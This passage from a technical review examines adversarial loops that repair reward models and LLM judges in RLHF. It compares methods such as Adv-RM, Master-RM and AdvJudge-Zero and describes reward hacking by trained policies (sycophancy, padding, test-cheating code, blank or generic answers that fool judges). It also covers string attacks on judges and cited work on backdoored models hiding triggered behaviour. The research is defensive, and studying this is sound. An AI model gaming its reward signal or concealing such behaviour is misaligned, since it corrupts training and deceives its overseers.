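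The entropy regularization and the optimistic update rule seem to help. When the reward model guided solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 85.2 percent with both. It fell to 80.9 percent without the entropy bonus, 79.2 without the optimistic updates and 78.4 without either. This is evidence that training was more effective, but it doesn't show that the players came near an equilibrium.

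### Two rounds of Adv-RM

Developers have mostly judged convergence by whether the attack still works. Bukharin and colleagues stopped Adv-RM after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. They also trained policies against the reward models from different rounds and scored the results with a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model. Two rounds gave the best policy, with minimal gain beyond that.

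Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's pairs made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting to responses that are too similar. If so, a larger batch from the same attacker can't replace further rounds, because the extra pairs add little new information.

Each round of Adv-RM takes as much computing time as a complete run of ordinary RLHF, according to the paper's figures. An ordinary run uses 224 hours of A100 processor time, 32 to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each Adv-RM round adds 192 hours to train an attacker and 32 to train a new reward model. Two rounds therefore bring the total to 672 hours, three times that of an ordinary run, and a third would bring it to 896. These figures are for 8-billion-parameter models, and the proportions could differ for larger ones.

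APRM's joint training uses less compute than retraining in rounds. It takes 72 processor hours, compared with 60 for the strongest earlier method. Both figures exclude policy training, so they aren't directly comparable with those for retraining in rounds, but joint training does avoid starting a new attacker every round.

Iterated RLHF leveled off at a similar point, after about three rounds in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. Part of this slowdown is expected. In Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds a gain proportional to $\log k$. Compared with the second round, the third therefore adds 58 percent as much and the fourth 42 percent, even if the search works equally well each time. But under that formula the gains never stop, so a plateau after two rounds needs another explanation.

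### Loops from 2026

Results from more recent loops differ on whether two rounds are enough. Dai and colleagues also stop after two, but only to save compute, and their adversary is still succeeding at that point. The adversary is a model that reads the rubric and tries to meet most of the criteria with a worthless answer. The same model also answers the task honestly without seeing the rubric, and the rubric counts as safe if the honest answer scores at least 0.20 higher.

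During training with a 9-billion-parameter model, the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch in 247 of 293 cases (84 percent). For rubrics that the loop repaired before training began, the useless answer's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer led on 33 percent of these tasks, up from 0.1 percent, but reached the safe margin on only 22 percent. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the loop accepts a rewrite only if a fresh attack happens to produce a smaller lead than before.

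Three differences between RRI and Adv-RM could explain why RRI's adversary keeps finding exploits for more rounds. RRI's adversary is given the criteria, while Adv-RM's gets only scores. It is also a frozen model that starts fresh on each rubric, so training can't narrow the range of attacks it tries. Finally, a rubric with a handful of criteria leaves out far more than a trained reward model does.

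The repairs helped even though they stopped early. Dai and colleagues train on all the tasks, including those whose rubrics the adversary still beats. Adding the adversary to their loop raised the policy's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks written by physicians, from 0.506 to 0.533. They chose two rounds of repair based on cost and did not compare one, two and three rounds.

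*CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds between an attacker and the defences of a language model. It concerns harmful requests rather than reward models, but it has the same structure. The defence gained 23 percentage points in one round and 10 in the next, which the paper describes as the characteristic sign of a converging game. Two numbers can't establish that, and the attacker's own record points in two directions:

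| Round | Share of attacks that succeeded | How convincing they were (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.38 |

The attacker's raw success rate rose each round, but the quality of its attacks declined. Used alone, the two measures would support opposite conclusions about the attacker's progress. PAIR, an existing multi-turn attack, remained the hardest to stop throughout.

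The longest of these experiments, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), runs for 24 iterations. It measures how an attacker's methods become less varied as it trains against a language model whose defences are also trained, with one defence update for every two attacker iterations. The attacker is rewarded only for success, so it has no incentive to try new methods once one works. The paper suggests that changing this reward might prevent the narrowing, but does not test this. The main comparisons were planned for the first 12 iterations, and the extension to 24 is exploratory. The experiment used only one attacker and one defender, both open models, so it can't show how common the problem is.

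APRM's regularization is supposed to prevent such narrowing, and the paper proves that every possible attack keeps a nonzero probability. That guarantee is weak at the published settings. If two wrong steps were equally likely at the start and the reward model accepts one of them 20 percentage points more often, an attacker following the optimal regularized strategy writes that step 22,000 times as often.

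Some loops do not test for convergence. Liang and colleagues end the search in ARES once it has found a target number of weaknesses or used up its attempts. Meta's fifteen generations of chat characters also had no natural end, because users and topics kept changing.

### A sound reward model or an exhausted attacker

When an attack stops working, either the reward model has few errors left that the attacker could reach, or the attacker has lost the ability to find them. The distinction matters because later policy training starts from different conditions and optimizes a different objective, so it may exploit errors the attacker missed.

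Adv-RM's result somewhat supports the more optimistic reading. Its attackers start from an ordinary language model rather than from an earlier attacker that may have lost its ability to find exploits. In the controlled experiment, the same procedure had succeeded on every held-out prompt against the original reward model, so its failure after retraining must be due to a change in the reward model.

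But the attack would also fail if its two reward models had come to share an error. The attacker's responses also had limited variety, which suggests that the 1,000 or so pairs per round covered a few kinds of exploit thoroughly and others not at all. The most defensible conclusion is that two rounds removed the exploits this attacker could find.

Zhang and colleagues show that a reward model's apparent robustness depends heavily on the effort behind the attack. Their untrained attacker rarely succeeded, so testing with it alone would have made the reward model look robust to gibberish.

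A failed attack is stronger evidence that a reward model is sound when the attacker is better at finding exploits. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that their reward model is sound. If the attacker would find an existing exploit 90 percent of the time, a failed attack raises that chance to 53 percent. If it would find one only 30 percent of the time, the chance rises to 14 percent. The number of test prompts also limits this evidence, because zero successes on 128 prompts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Reinforcement learning can make responses much rarer than that common.

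Training against attacks can also hide a fault. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on language models with an implanted bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger and concealing the behaviour. The experiment didn't test reward models, but a retrained reward model could likewise learn to penalize the attacker's particular wording and keep the underlying error.

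Developers can run a few checks to tell the two readings apart. They can run the latest attacker on the original reward model. If it finds a narrower range of exploits than earlier attackers did, it has deteriorated. They can also track how varied and how bad its successful responses are, since *CHASE* shows that a success rate can hide a collapse in quality. The most informative check is to start a new attacker that uses a different method, such as reading the reward model's activations or using human labels for guidance instead of a second reward model. At 224 processor hours per round, a third pass with the same attacker is probably a worse use of compute than a first pass with a different one.

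## How much overoptimization the loop removes

Developers repair a reward model to get a better policy, so the most direct test of a repair is to train a new policy against the repaired model. Researchers have checked whether the gold reward starts to fall later in training, whether it reaches a higher peak, and whether the finished policy shows less of a particular bad behaviour, such as sycophancy.

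### When the measures disagree

Retraining the reward model can delay the decline in gold reward without producing a better policy. Gao and colleagues modeled the gold reward under best-of-$n$ sampling as $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5, when $d$ is 5. Suppose that retraining halves $\beta$ but also makes the reward model worse at recognizing good responses, which lowers $\alpha$ to 0.7. The gold reward then peaks when $d$ is 7, so the decline starts at a KL divergence of 49 instead of 25, but the peak is slightly lower, at 2.45.

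Measuring the delay in training steps can be misleading, because a reward model whose scores differ less between responses changes the policy more slowly. This postpones the decline even if every exploit remains.

Gao and colleagues also measured overoptimization by the gap between the proxy and gold scores. This gap is hard to compare across repairs, because it shrinks whenever a retrained model simply gives lower scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, therefore score all their policies with the original reward model, which none of the compared runs trained against. They also try to predict how the gap will change before any training takes place:

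$$\Delta\,\text{gap} \;\approx\; \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\text{gap},\,\Delta r)\big]$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the repair's change to a response's score, and the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt. Early in training, $\kappa$ grows with the number of steps. If a repair lowers the scores of exactly the responses that the old model overrated, the covariance is negative and the gap should shrink. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the covariance is zero and the gap should stay the same.

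The researchers tested this with controlled edits to a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, such as raising or lowering its score for headers. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the order had reversed, seemingly because some policies had moved much farther than others. Real upgrades of the reward model kept their order, but a developer who compares repairs in short runs could still pick the one that does worst in a long run.

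### Adv-RM: more room for error, nearly the same best policy

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against reward models retrained with Adv-RM. In their simulated setting, where the 70-billion-parameter gold model scored the policies, Adv-RM did at least as well as every alternative they tried. Its policies showed little overoptimization, and their responses grew only a little longer. But its best policy was only slightly better than the best from other methods. Most of the benefit came from the gold reward staying high as training continued.

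The second setting used real preference data and had no gold model, so two language models and the 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. With an ordinary reward model, the policy was best after about 80 steps. With Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with the ordinary one. If the judges missed some exploits, as Llama 405B did when it judged Adv-RM's attacks, they probably overrated the policies trained with the ordinary reward model, and the true difference is larger.

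Adv-RM mainly gives developers more room for error in deciding when to stop training, since they usually can't see the gold reward. A developer who could see it would stop at the peak and gain little from Adv-RM, which triples the compute.

Developers can prevent some overoptimization with less compute. Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with RRM, which adds responses from other prompts, and with two ensembles, one that averages the reward models' scores and one that also subtracts a penalty for disagreement. RRM was a strong baseline, though training with Adv-RM was much more stable. RRM needs no attacker. If training time grows in proportion to the data, RRM would take roughly 160 extra processor hours even with five times as much added data, whereas two rounds of Adv-RM take 448. The two methods can also be combined.

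Standard accuracy tests would hardly have revealed the benefit. On RewardBench, the ordinary reward model scored 83.3 percent and the repaired one 84.0.

### Why removing one exploit buys little time

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give a rough account of what determines when exploitation starts. They planted up to 14 known exploits in the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then trained the model on maths problems with language models as judges. They calculated each exploit's exposure, which is the number of times per training step that the starting policy would use it and get rewarded. If the policy writes an exploit in 10 of a step's 256 responses and the judge accepts it 80 percent of the time, the exposure is 8.

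In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the exploit with the highest exposure came first. These exploits had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then, and the time they took was roughly inversely proportional to their exposure.

The researchers then blocked the winning exploit by rule in two of these runs, but another exploit took its place only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Such short delays are unsurprising. If an exploit takes hold after 400 rewards, one with an exposure of 8 needs 50 steps and one with an exposure of 6 needs 67, so blocking the first gains 17 steps. By the same reasoning, tripling the length of useful training would require cutting the exposure of every leading exploit to a third.

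Two runs with planted exploits are weak evidence, and reward models that give graded scores may behave differently. But if the account is roughly right, training stayed useful for longer with Adv-RM because its repairs weakened several exploits, not just one.

### Less sycophancy, padding and cheating

Beigi and colleagues measured three bad behaviours in the finished policies: sycophancy, padding, and programs that cheat on visible tests. Their comparison includes Adv-RM, a reward model retrained on their Hacker's responses, and their own method, in which the Auditor cuts the reward for suspected exploits. It also includes an ensemble and two methods that change how the reward model is built. ODIN separates length from quality, and InFoRM limits how much information the reward model can use.

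The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages in brackets show how much of the increase under ordinary training (PPO) each method removed. For example, PPO raised sycophancy by 33.5 points, from 34.1 to 67.6. Retraining on the Hacker's responses lowered it to 43.1, which removed 24.5 points, or 73 percent of the increase. The last column gives helpfulness on the sycophancy task, because a policy could avoid all three behaviours by learning nothing.

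| Method | Sycophancy rate | Length in tokens | Cheating programs (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 | 44.8 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 | 79.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8 (41%) | 261 (40%) | 43.7 (25%) | 70.1 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 (53%) | 219 (61%) | 40.6 (31%) | 66.9 |
| ODIN | 48.4 (57%) | 192 (75%) | 38.2 (35%) | 67.2 |
| InFoRM | 43.7 (71%) | 206 (68%) | 36.1 (39%) | 65.2 |
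| Adv-RM | 47.6 (60%) | 198 (72%) | 36.4 (39%) | 72.8 |
| Retraining on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 (73%) | 184 (79%) | 32.3 (46%) | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4 (93%) | 157 (92%) | 18.4 (73%) | 78.6 |

Both forms of retraining removed most of the added sycophancy and padding but less than half of the cheating. Even after retraining on the Hacker's responses, cheating appeared in about a third of the programs, more than eight times the starting rate. The shares were similar for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

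Adv-RM removed about as much overoptimization as ODIN and InFoRM, neither of which searches for exploits. Its advantage over them was in helpfulness, where it kept 81 percent of PPO's gain, compared with 59 percent for InFoRM. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on sycophancy and cheating to faults that its two reward models share.

Retraining on the Hacker's responses reduced all three bad behaviours more than Adv-RM did, for all three models. But when GPT-4o compared the policies' responses with those of the starting model, Adv-RM had the higher win rate in all nine cases. On sycophancy with Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the win rate was 66.2 percent for Adv-RM and 64.8 percent for retraining on the Hacker's responses.

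The Auditor's lead over retraining warrants some caution because its own designers ran the comparison and chose its penalty strength separately for each task. They also ran only one round of retraining on the Hacker's responses, and they don't report how many rounds they ran for Adv-RM.

If a second round had removed the same share of what the first round left, the total reduction would have reached 93 percent for sycophancy, 96 percent for length and 71 percent for cheating, almost the same as the Auditor's. That is optimistic, because later rounds usually help less, and helpfulness might have fallen further. But the published results don't rule it out, so they are weak evidence that an Auditor works better than a loop.

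### Training on edited responses

Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models they had trained not to raise a score after a useless edit. Their strongest method combines four kinds of change: simple misspellings and word changes, token swaps that follow the reward model's gradients, small shifts in the tokens' internal representations, and unrelated sentences. The method is closely related to the loop, but it generates these changes while the reward model trains, so it has no rounds and no attacker that writes whole responses.

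The experiments used policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters, each trained against reward models of the same size. They compared an ordinary reward model with two adversarially trained ones, one at medium strength and one at high strength, and used two KL penalty weights with each. To keep rewards comparable, each reward model's scores were rescaled using its scores for the starting model's responses.

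Policies tended to drift most from the starting model with the ordinary reward model, less with medium-strength adversarial training, and least with high-strength training. Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows how often, in percent, it preferred each policy to the starting model.

| Reward model | KL weight 0.01 | KL weight 0.02 |
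|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| Medium adversarial training | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| High adversarial training | 57.7 | 55.1 |

At the lower KL weight, the medium-strength policy won 46.3 percent of direct comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 42.6 percent, and the rest were ties. At the higher weight, it won 46.1 percent and lost 39.9 percent. These differences are statistically significant but small.

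Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower drift and the better responses as signs of reduced reward hacking. Lower drift alone can't explain the improvement, because doubling the KL weight should also keep a policy closer to where it started, yet doing so made the ordinary policy worse.

However, the ordinary policy seems not to have passed its peak yet, because it still benefited from a weaker penalty in the same results. If so, the experiment shows that adversarial training gives a better reward signal during the useful part of training, but not how much later the decline would begin. Measuring that delay would require longer runs or runs with a much smaller penalty.

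High-strength training raised the reward model's loss on ordinary preference pairs above that of the unmodified model, but policies trained against it were still better than those trained against the unmodified model. As with Adv-RM, accuracy on ordinary pairs poorly predicted how well a reward model would hold up in training.

### Larger and newer models

None of these policies had more than 8 billion parameters, and the clearest gold-reward curves, those of Wolf and colleagues, came from a policy with 410 million. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) repaired a larger and newer model, Qwen3-30B, used to judge maths answers. The judge sees a reference answer and replies yes or no. They searched for short strings that it wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it once to reject them. They then trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters ten times against the original judge and ten times against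 the repaired one.

On average, the original judge wrongly accepted 655 of 8,000 answers per run, and the repaired judge wrongly accepted 42, a 94 percent reduction. Five of the ten runs with the original judge collapsed, defined as at least 200 wrong acceptances, and none with the repaired judge did. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, collapsed runs fell from three to zero.

This is strong evidence that one repair can prevent collapse, but the exploits were crude. Across both sets of problems, 88 percent of the answers that the original judge wrongly accepted were blank, and a simple rule could have rejected them. The policy's accuracy on the first set rose only from 15.4 to 19.0 percent, and its answers still became very short in two of the ten runs with the repaired judge.

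A stronger policy may also need the repair less. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the original judge, the three runs produced only 96, 164 and 191 wrong acceptances. The larger policy could solve more of the problems and exploited the judge less.

Other evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found similar overoptimization in larger and smaller policies. But as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) points out, they compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and noted that the result contradicted other internal findings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar results across three policy sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. At each size, about 39 percent of the new credit a weak grader gave was wrong early in training, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end.

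The quality of the grader seems to matter more. In the same paper, a policy trained with a weak grader peaked at step 200, but one trained with a stronger grader was still improving when the run ended. Similarly, in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

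Experiments with small models can show that a repair helps, because the repaired and unrepaired reward models are the same size, but the percentages may not carry over to larger models. A large reward model may have fewer crude faults for retraining to remove, and the faults that remain may be harder to find and label. None of these experiments compares a repaired small reward model with an unrepaired larger one at equal cost, though many developers have to choose between the two.

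Size alone doesn't make a reward model robust, though. When Tamber and colleagues attacked Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion model was generally the hardest to exploit, and the 8-billion model was the most likely to raise its score when they inserted an unrelated sentence.

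## Whether a repaired reward model resists exploits it has not seen

A repaired reward model should give low scores to the exploits in its training data, even if it has learned only what they look like and not what is wrong with them. To find out what it has learned, researchers have to test it against a new policy or a new kind of attacker.

### New policies trained on finished reward models

The problem showed up in early work on video games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games while a reward model learned from comparisons of the agents' play. It then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

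The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although the finished reward model already reflected up to 6,800 comparisons and should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their true score fell while the predicted reward rose sharply. Presumably, feedback during the original run had fixed the loopholes that the first agents used, and the new agents found others. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting feedback.

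McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for conditions that make this failure worse. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the first agent trained between batches of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the first agent but made the second one worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons then showed mostly good running, so the reward model had little information about the poor running a new agent starts with.

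In a simpler two-room world, the first agent rarely visited one room, and a single reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some new agents then earned almost nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent.

Their explanation for HalfCheetah also supports pooling data from every round, because the earliest batches show how an untrained policy behaves. Pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues too, but all the policies in their runs started from the same model and trained the same way, so no reward model was tested on a very different policy.

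A repair may also work less well when policies train for longer. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a human-written reward function and learn a correction from comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in three simulated control tasks, but in one of them performance declined when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

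### Master-RM and a later attack

The best-documented case in language models involves judges that compare an answer with a reference and reply yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that when they trained a policy with such a judge, the policy's responses shrank to generic opening phrases that contained no answer, and the judge still accepted them. The researchers then tested ten empty or generic responses on many judges. GPT-4o accepted some of them up to 35 percent of the time, and two large open models accepted one of them 60 to 90 percent of the time.

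For the repair, they started with an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. They sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution for each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. These labels are likely to be correct, because the first sentence of a worked solution rarely contains the answer. They then trained a judge called Master-RM, in 7 and 32 billion parameter versions, on all 180,000 examples.

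Master-RM accepted almost none of the ten test responses, although the larger version still accepted some about 5 percent of the time on one dataset. None of the ten was in the training data, and some were only punctuation, unlike the sentences added to that data. The smaller version's verdicts also agreed with GPT-4o's as closely as those of an earlier judge trained without the 20,000 examples did. The repair therefore generalized somewhat, at least to other responses without content.

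Li and colleagues later automated the search with AdvJudge-Zero, which uses a model's own predictions of likely text to propose short strings and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from no to yes. In tests on six general-purpose judges, it fooled the judge more than 90 percent of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

That figure is an upper limit, because the string replaced the whole response and an attack counted as successful if any string worked from a pool that could hold several hundred or more. A typical single string worked about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers instead added the strings to the end of a wrong solution, the rate was 27.5 percent for one small Llama judge and at most 23 percent for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

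Li and colleagues tested Master-RM only with strings they had found on other models. They also tested the earlier judge, which has the same base model as the smaller Master-RM but was trained on only the original 160,000 examples. Comparing these two shows the effect of the 20,000 added examples. The table gives the percentage of wrong responses that each judge accepted.

| Attack | Dataset | Earlier judge | Master-RM (7B) |
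|---|---|---|---|
| Blank response | General reasoning | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| One generic opening | General reasoning | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Strings from AdvJudge-Zero | AIME (competition maths) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Strings from AdvJudge-Zero | MATH | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Strings from AdvJudge-Zero | GSM8K | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Strings from AdvJudge-Zero | Mixed subjects | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The added examples greatly reduced the weakness they targeted but hardly changed how the judge responded to the new strings. Master-RM's fairly low rates in the last four rows must therefore come mostly from its base model and original training. This is evidence that retraining protects against the kinds of exploit it covers but does little against other kinds.

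The evidence is limited because a search run directly on Master-RM might find more exploits. But neither judge accepted a wrong solution when one of the strings was added to the end, so these exploits may rarely matter in practice.

### Retraining on what the search found

Li and colleagues used their strings to repair both the Qwen3-30B judge and Omni-Judge, a maths judge built on Llama. They trained Omni-Judge on strings found on Llama models and tested it on strings found on Qwen and Gemma models. They sorted the training strings into nine kinds by how they seemed to work, such as strings that imitate the markers that structure a conversation and strings that are scraps of ordinary formatting. The table shows how often each version of Omni-Judge accepted a wrong response.

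| Strings used for retraining | Llama strings (%) | New strings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 30.4 |
| All 265, chosen at random | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| All 265, with each kind equally frequent | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Ten, covering all nine kinds | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| The ten that worked on the most questions | 1.3 | 98.2 |

Every repaired reward model rejects nearly all of the Llama strings, but the models accept anywhere from 4 to 98 percent of new strings, depending on the repair. A developer who tested only known exploits could not have identified which repair was best or worst.

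Retraining the judge on the ten most widely effective strings left it far more vulnerable to new strings than no retraining. This may be because half of the retraining examples were correct answers surrounded by untidy text, which the judge was trained to accept. If the bad examples are all alike, the judge can learn to reject that one pattern and accept any other untidy text. Each of the two ten-string results comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could change.

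The base model also matters. The Qwen3-30B judge accepted 98.3 percent of the new strings before retraining and 0.4 percent afterwards, even with randomly chosen strings. For another Qwen judge, the number of training strings made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues then repeated the search on two unrepaired models with a different random seed and kept the 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. For 10.3 percent of questions, at least one of these strings fooled the repaired Qwen3-30B judge. The rate was 12.3 percent for the best-repaired version of Omni-Judge they tested. The Qwen judge's rate is much higher than 0.4 percent, but part of the increase may come from the larger pool, since each additional string is another chance to fool the judge.

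A search using the repaired judges' own predictions found no exploits in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge and 807 on the Qwen3-30B judge. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence of robustness, because before the repair the same kind of search mostly produced plausible answers, and the few real exploits it found each worked on only one question.

The strongest evidence that a repair can generalize comes from the blank answers that policies learned to give when Li and colleagues trained them against the Qwen3-30B judge. According to the paper, the retraining strings did not cover blank answers, yet the number accepted over 20 training runs fell from 11,594 with the original judge to 74 with the repaired one. However, blank answers are similar to scraps of formatting, so this shows that the repair extended to a similar kind of exploit, not to exploits in general.

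### When one attacker fails and another succeeds

One attacker's failure does not show that a judge will resist others. Li and colleagues tested another judge, General-Verifier, without repairing it, and their strings from other models fooled it less than 4 percent of the time on every dataset. But ten responses that imitated the layout of its instructions fooled it on 32 percent of MATH problems.

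All five runs that used the judge to train a policy collapsed, and about half of each run's 8,000 outputs were wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge had a different weakness. If a response broke off before giving an answer, the judge sometimes supplied one and then approved the response.

Even the same attack can give different results in different studies. Zhao and colleagues report that General-Verifier accepted a single blank space on 66.8 percent of MATH problems. Li and colleagues report an acceptance rate of zero on the same benchmark for the whole set of ten responses, perhaps because they set up the judge differently. Developers therefore need to test a repaired judge with the exact instructions and formatting they will use in training.

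### What transfers between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues found that Adv-RM's attacks transferred weakly between Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model and the others, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. If exploits worked equally well on every reward model, developers could share a collection of them, and resisting the collection would be good evidence of robustness.

Part of this result follows from the method, because the attacker learns to write responses that a second reward model scores low. In the attack on the larger Nemotron model, the second model was the smaller Nemotron. The attack on the smaller Nemotron used a different second model, so its failure to transfer to the larger Nemotron is better evidence that the two have different flaws.

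Because Adv-RM retrains from scratch, the new reward model might lack many of the old one's flaws even without the added pairs. In the controlled experiment, a second model trained on the same data in a different order already gave the exploits low scores. A new model's resistance to old attacks is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

Bukharin and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new attacker against each new reward model. An ordinary retrained model should have flaws of its own for that attacker to find, so the attacker's failure after two rounds suggests that the added pairs also protected against undiscovered flaws. But they did not try a different kind of attacker on the repaired model.

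Exploits can transfer between models more easily when the search for them doesn't discourage transfer. Li and colleagues took strings found on a small Llama judge and tested them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. The share of bad responses scoring at least 4 rose from 37.7 to 80.9 percent. This result comes from a single target in the same model family as the judge.

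### What transfers between kinds of exploit

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a defence against one bad behaviour also helps against others. They trained their Auditor, the network that detects suspected exploits and lowers their reward, on one behaviour and measured all three. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Length (tokens) | Cheating programs (%) |
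|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Cheating programs | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked almost as well against long answers as one trained on length, and vice versa. Neither helped much against cheating programs. Detection scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were 0.75 to 0.77 when the Auditor was trained on one of sycophancy and length and tested on the other, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when it was transferred to or from cheating programs.

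A Hacker trained only to cheat on programs also became more sycophantic, even though its training did not reward sycophancy. Its sycophancy rate was 58.7 percent, compared with 36.2 percent for the starting model. Of the three behaviours, cheating on programs spilled over most into the others, so leaving it out of the search would be especially harmful. An Auditor for sycophancy or length would provide little protection against it.

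If retrained reward models behave like the Auditor, developers need examples from every family of related exploits, but not of every exploit. The Omni-Judge results also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. But nobody has a complete list of families, and developers learn which exploits belong together only by testing them. The Auditor reads a reward model's internal activations, so its pattern of transfer may not carry over to retraining.

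### A test with a different kind of attacker

Most published tests, including those of REFORM, use an attack similar to the one that found the exploits for retraining, and the plateaus after two or three rounds come from repeating the same kind of search. A better test would attack the model after the last round with a method not used in any earlier round, such as learning from human labels.

Developers should fix the attacker's budget in advance, because a search that stops whenever the results look good can support any conclusion. One reasonable budget is a set number of human labels plus 192 processor hours, the amount needed to train one Adv-RM attacker. People who took no part in the retraining loop should then judge whether the responses the attacker finds are bad.

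The attacker should get the same budget against three reward models:

- the original one
- the repaired one
- a control trained from scratch on the original data plus as many ordinary pairs as the repair added

The control is necessary because a new training run or more data could remove some flaws without any adversarial examples.

Suppose the new attacker succeeds on 60 percent of prompts against the control. If it also succeeds on about 60 percent against the repaired model, the loop removed only the kinds of exploit it had found. If it succeeds on only 10 percent, the reward model learned something that carries over to new attacks. But if the attacker succeeds on only 5 percent against the control, it is too weak for developers to learn much from the test.

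Detecting a smaller difference, such as 60 percent versus 50 percent, would take roughly 400 prompts per reward model. Developers would also need to train the attacker several times, because different runs can find different exploits.

Researchers should also train a new policy against each reward model, well past the usual stopping point, and score the policy independently. General-Verifier shows that a policy can find exploits that an attacker misses. Li and colleagues came closest to this test, but their main comparison used a very small policy whose exploits were mostly blank answers.

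If the new attacker succeeds, developers will want to add the exploits it finds to the training data. Once they do, that attacker is no longer an independent test, so they need to reserve at least one other kind of attacker for testing.
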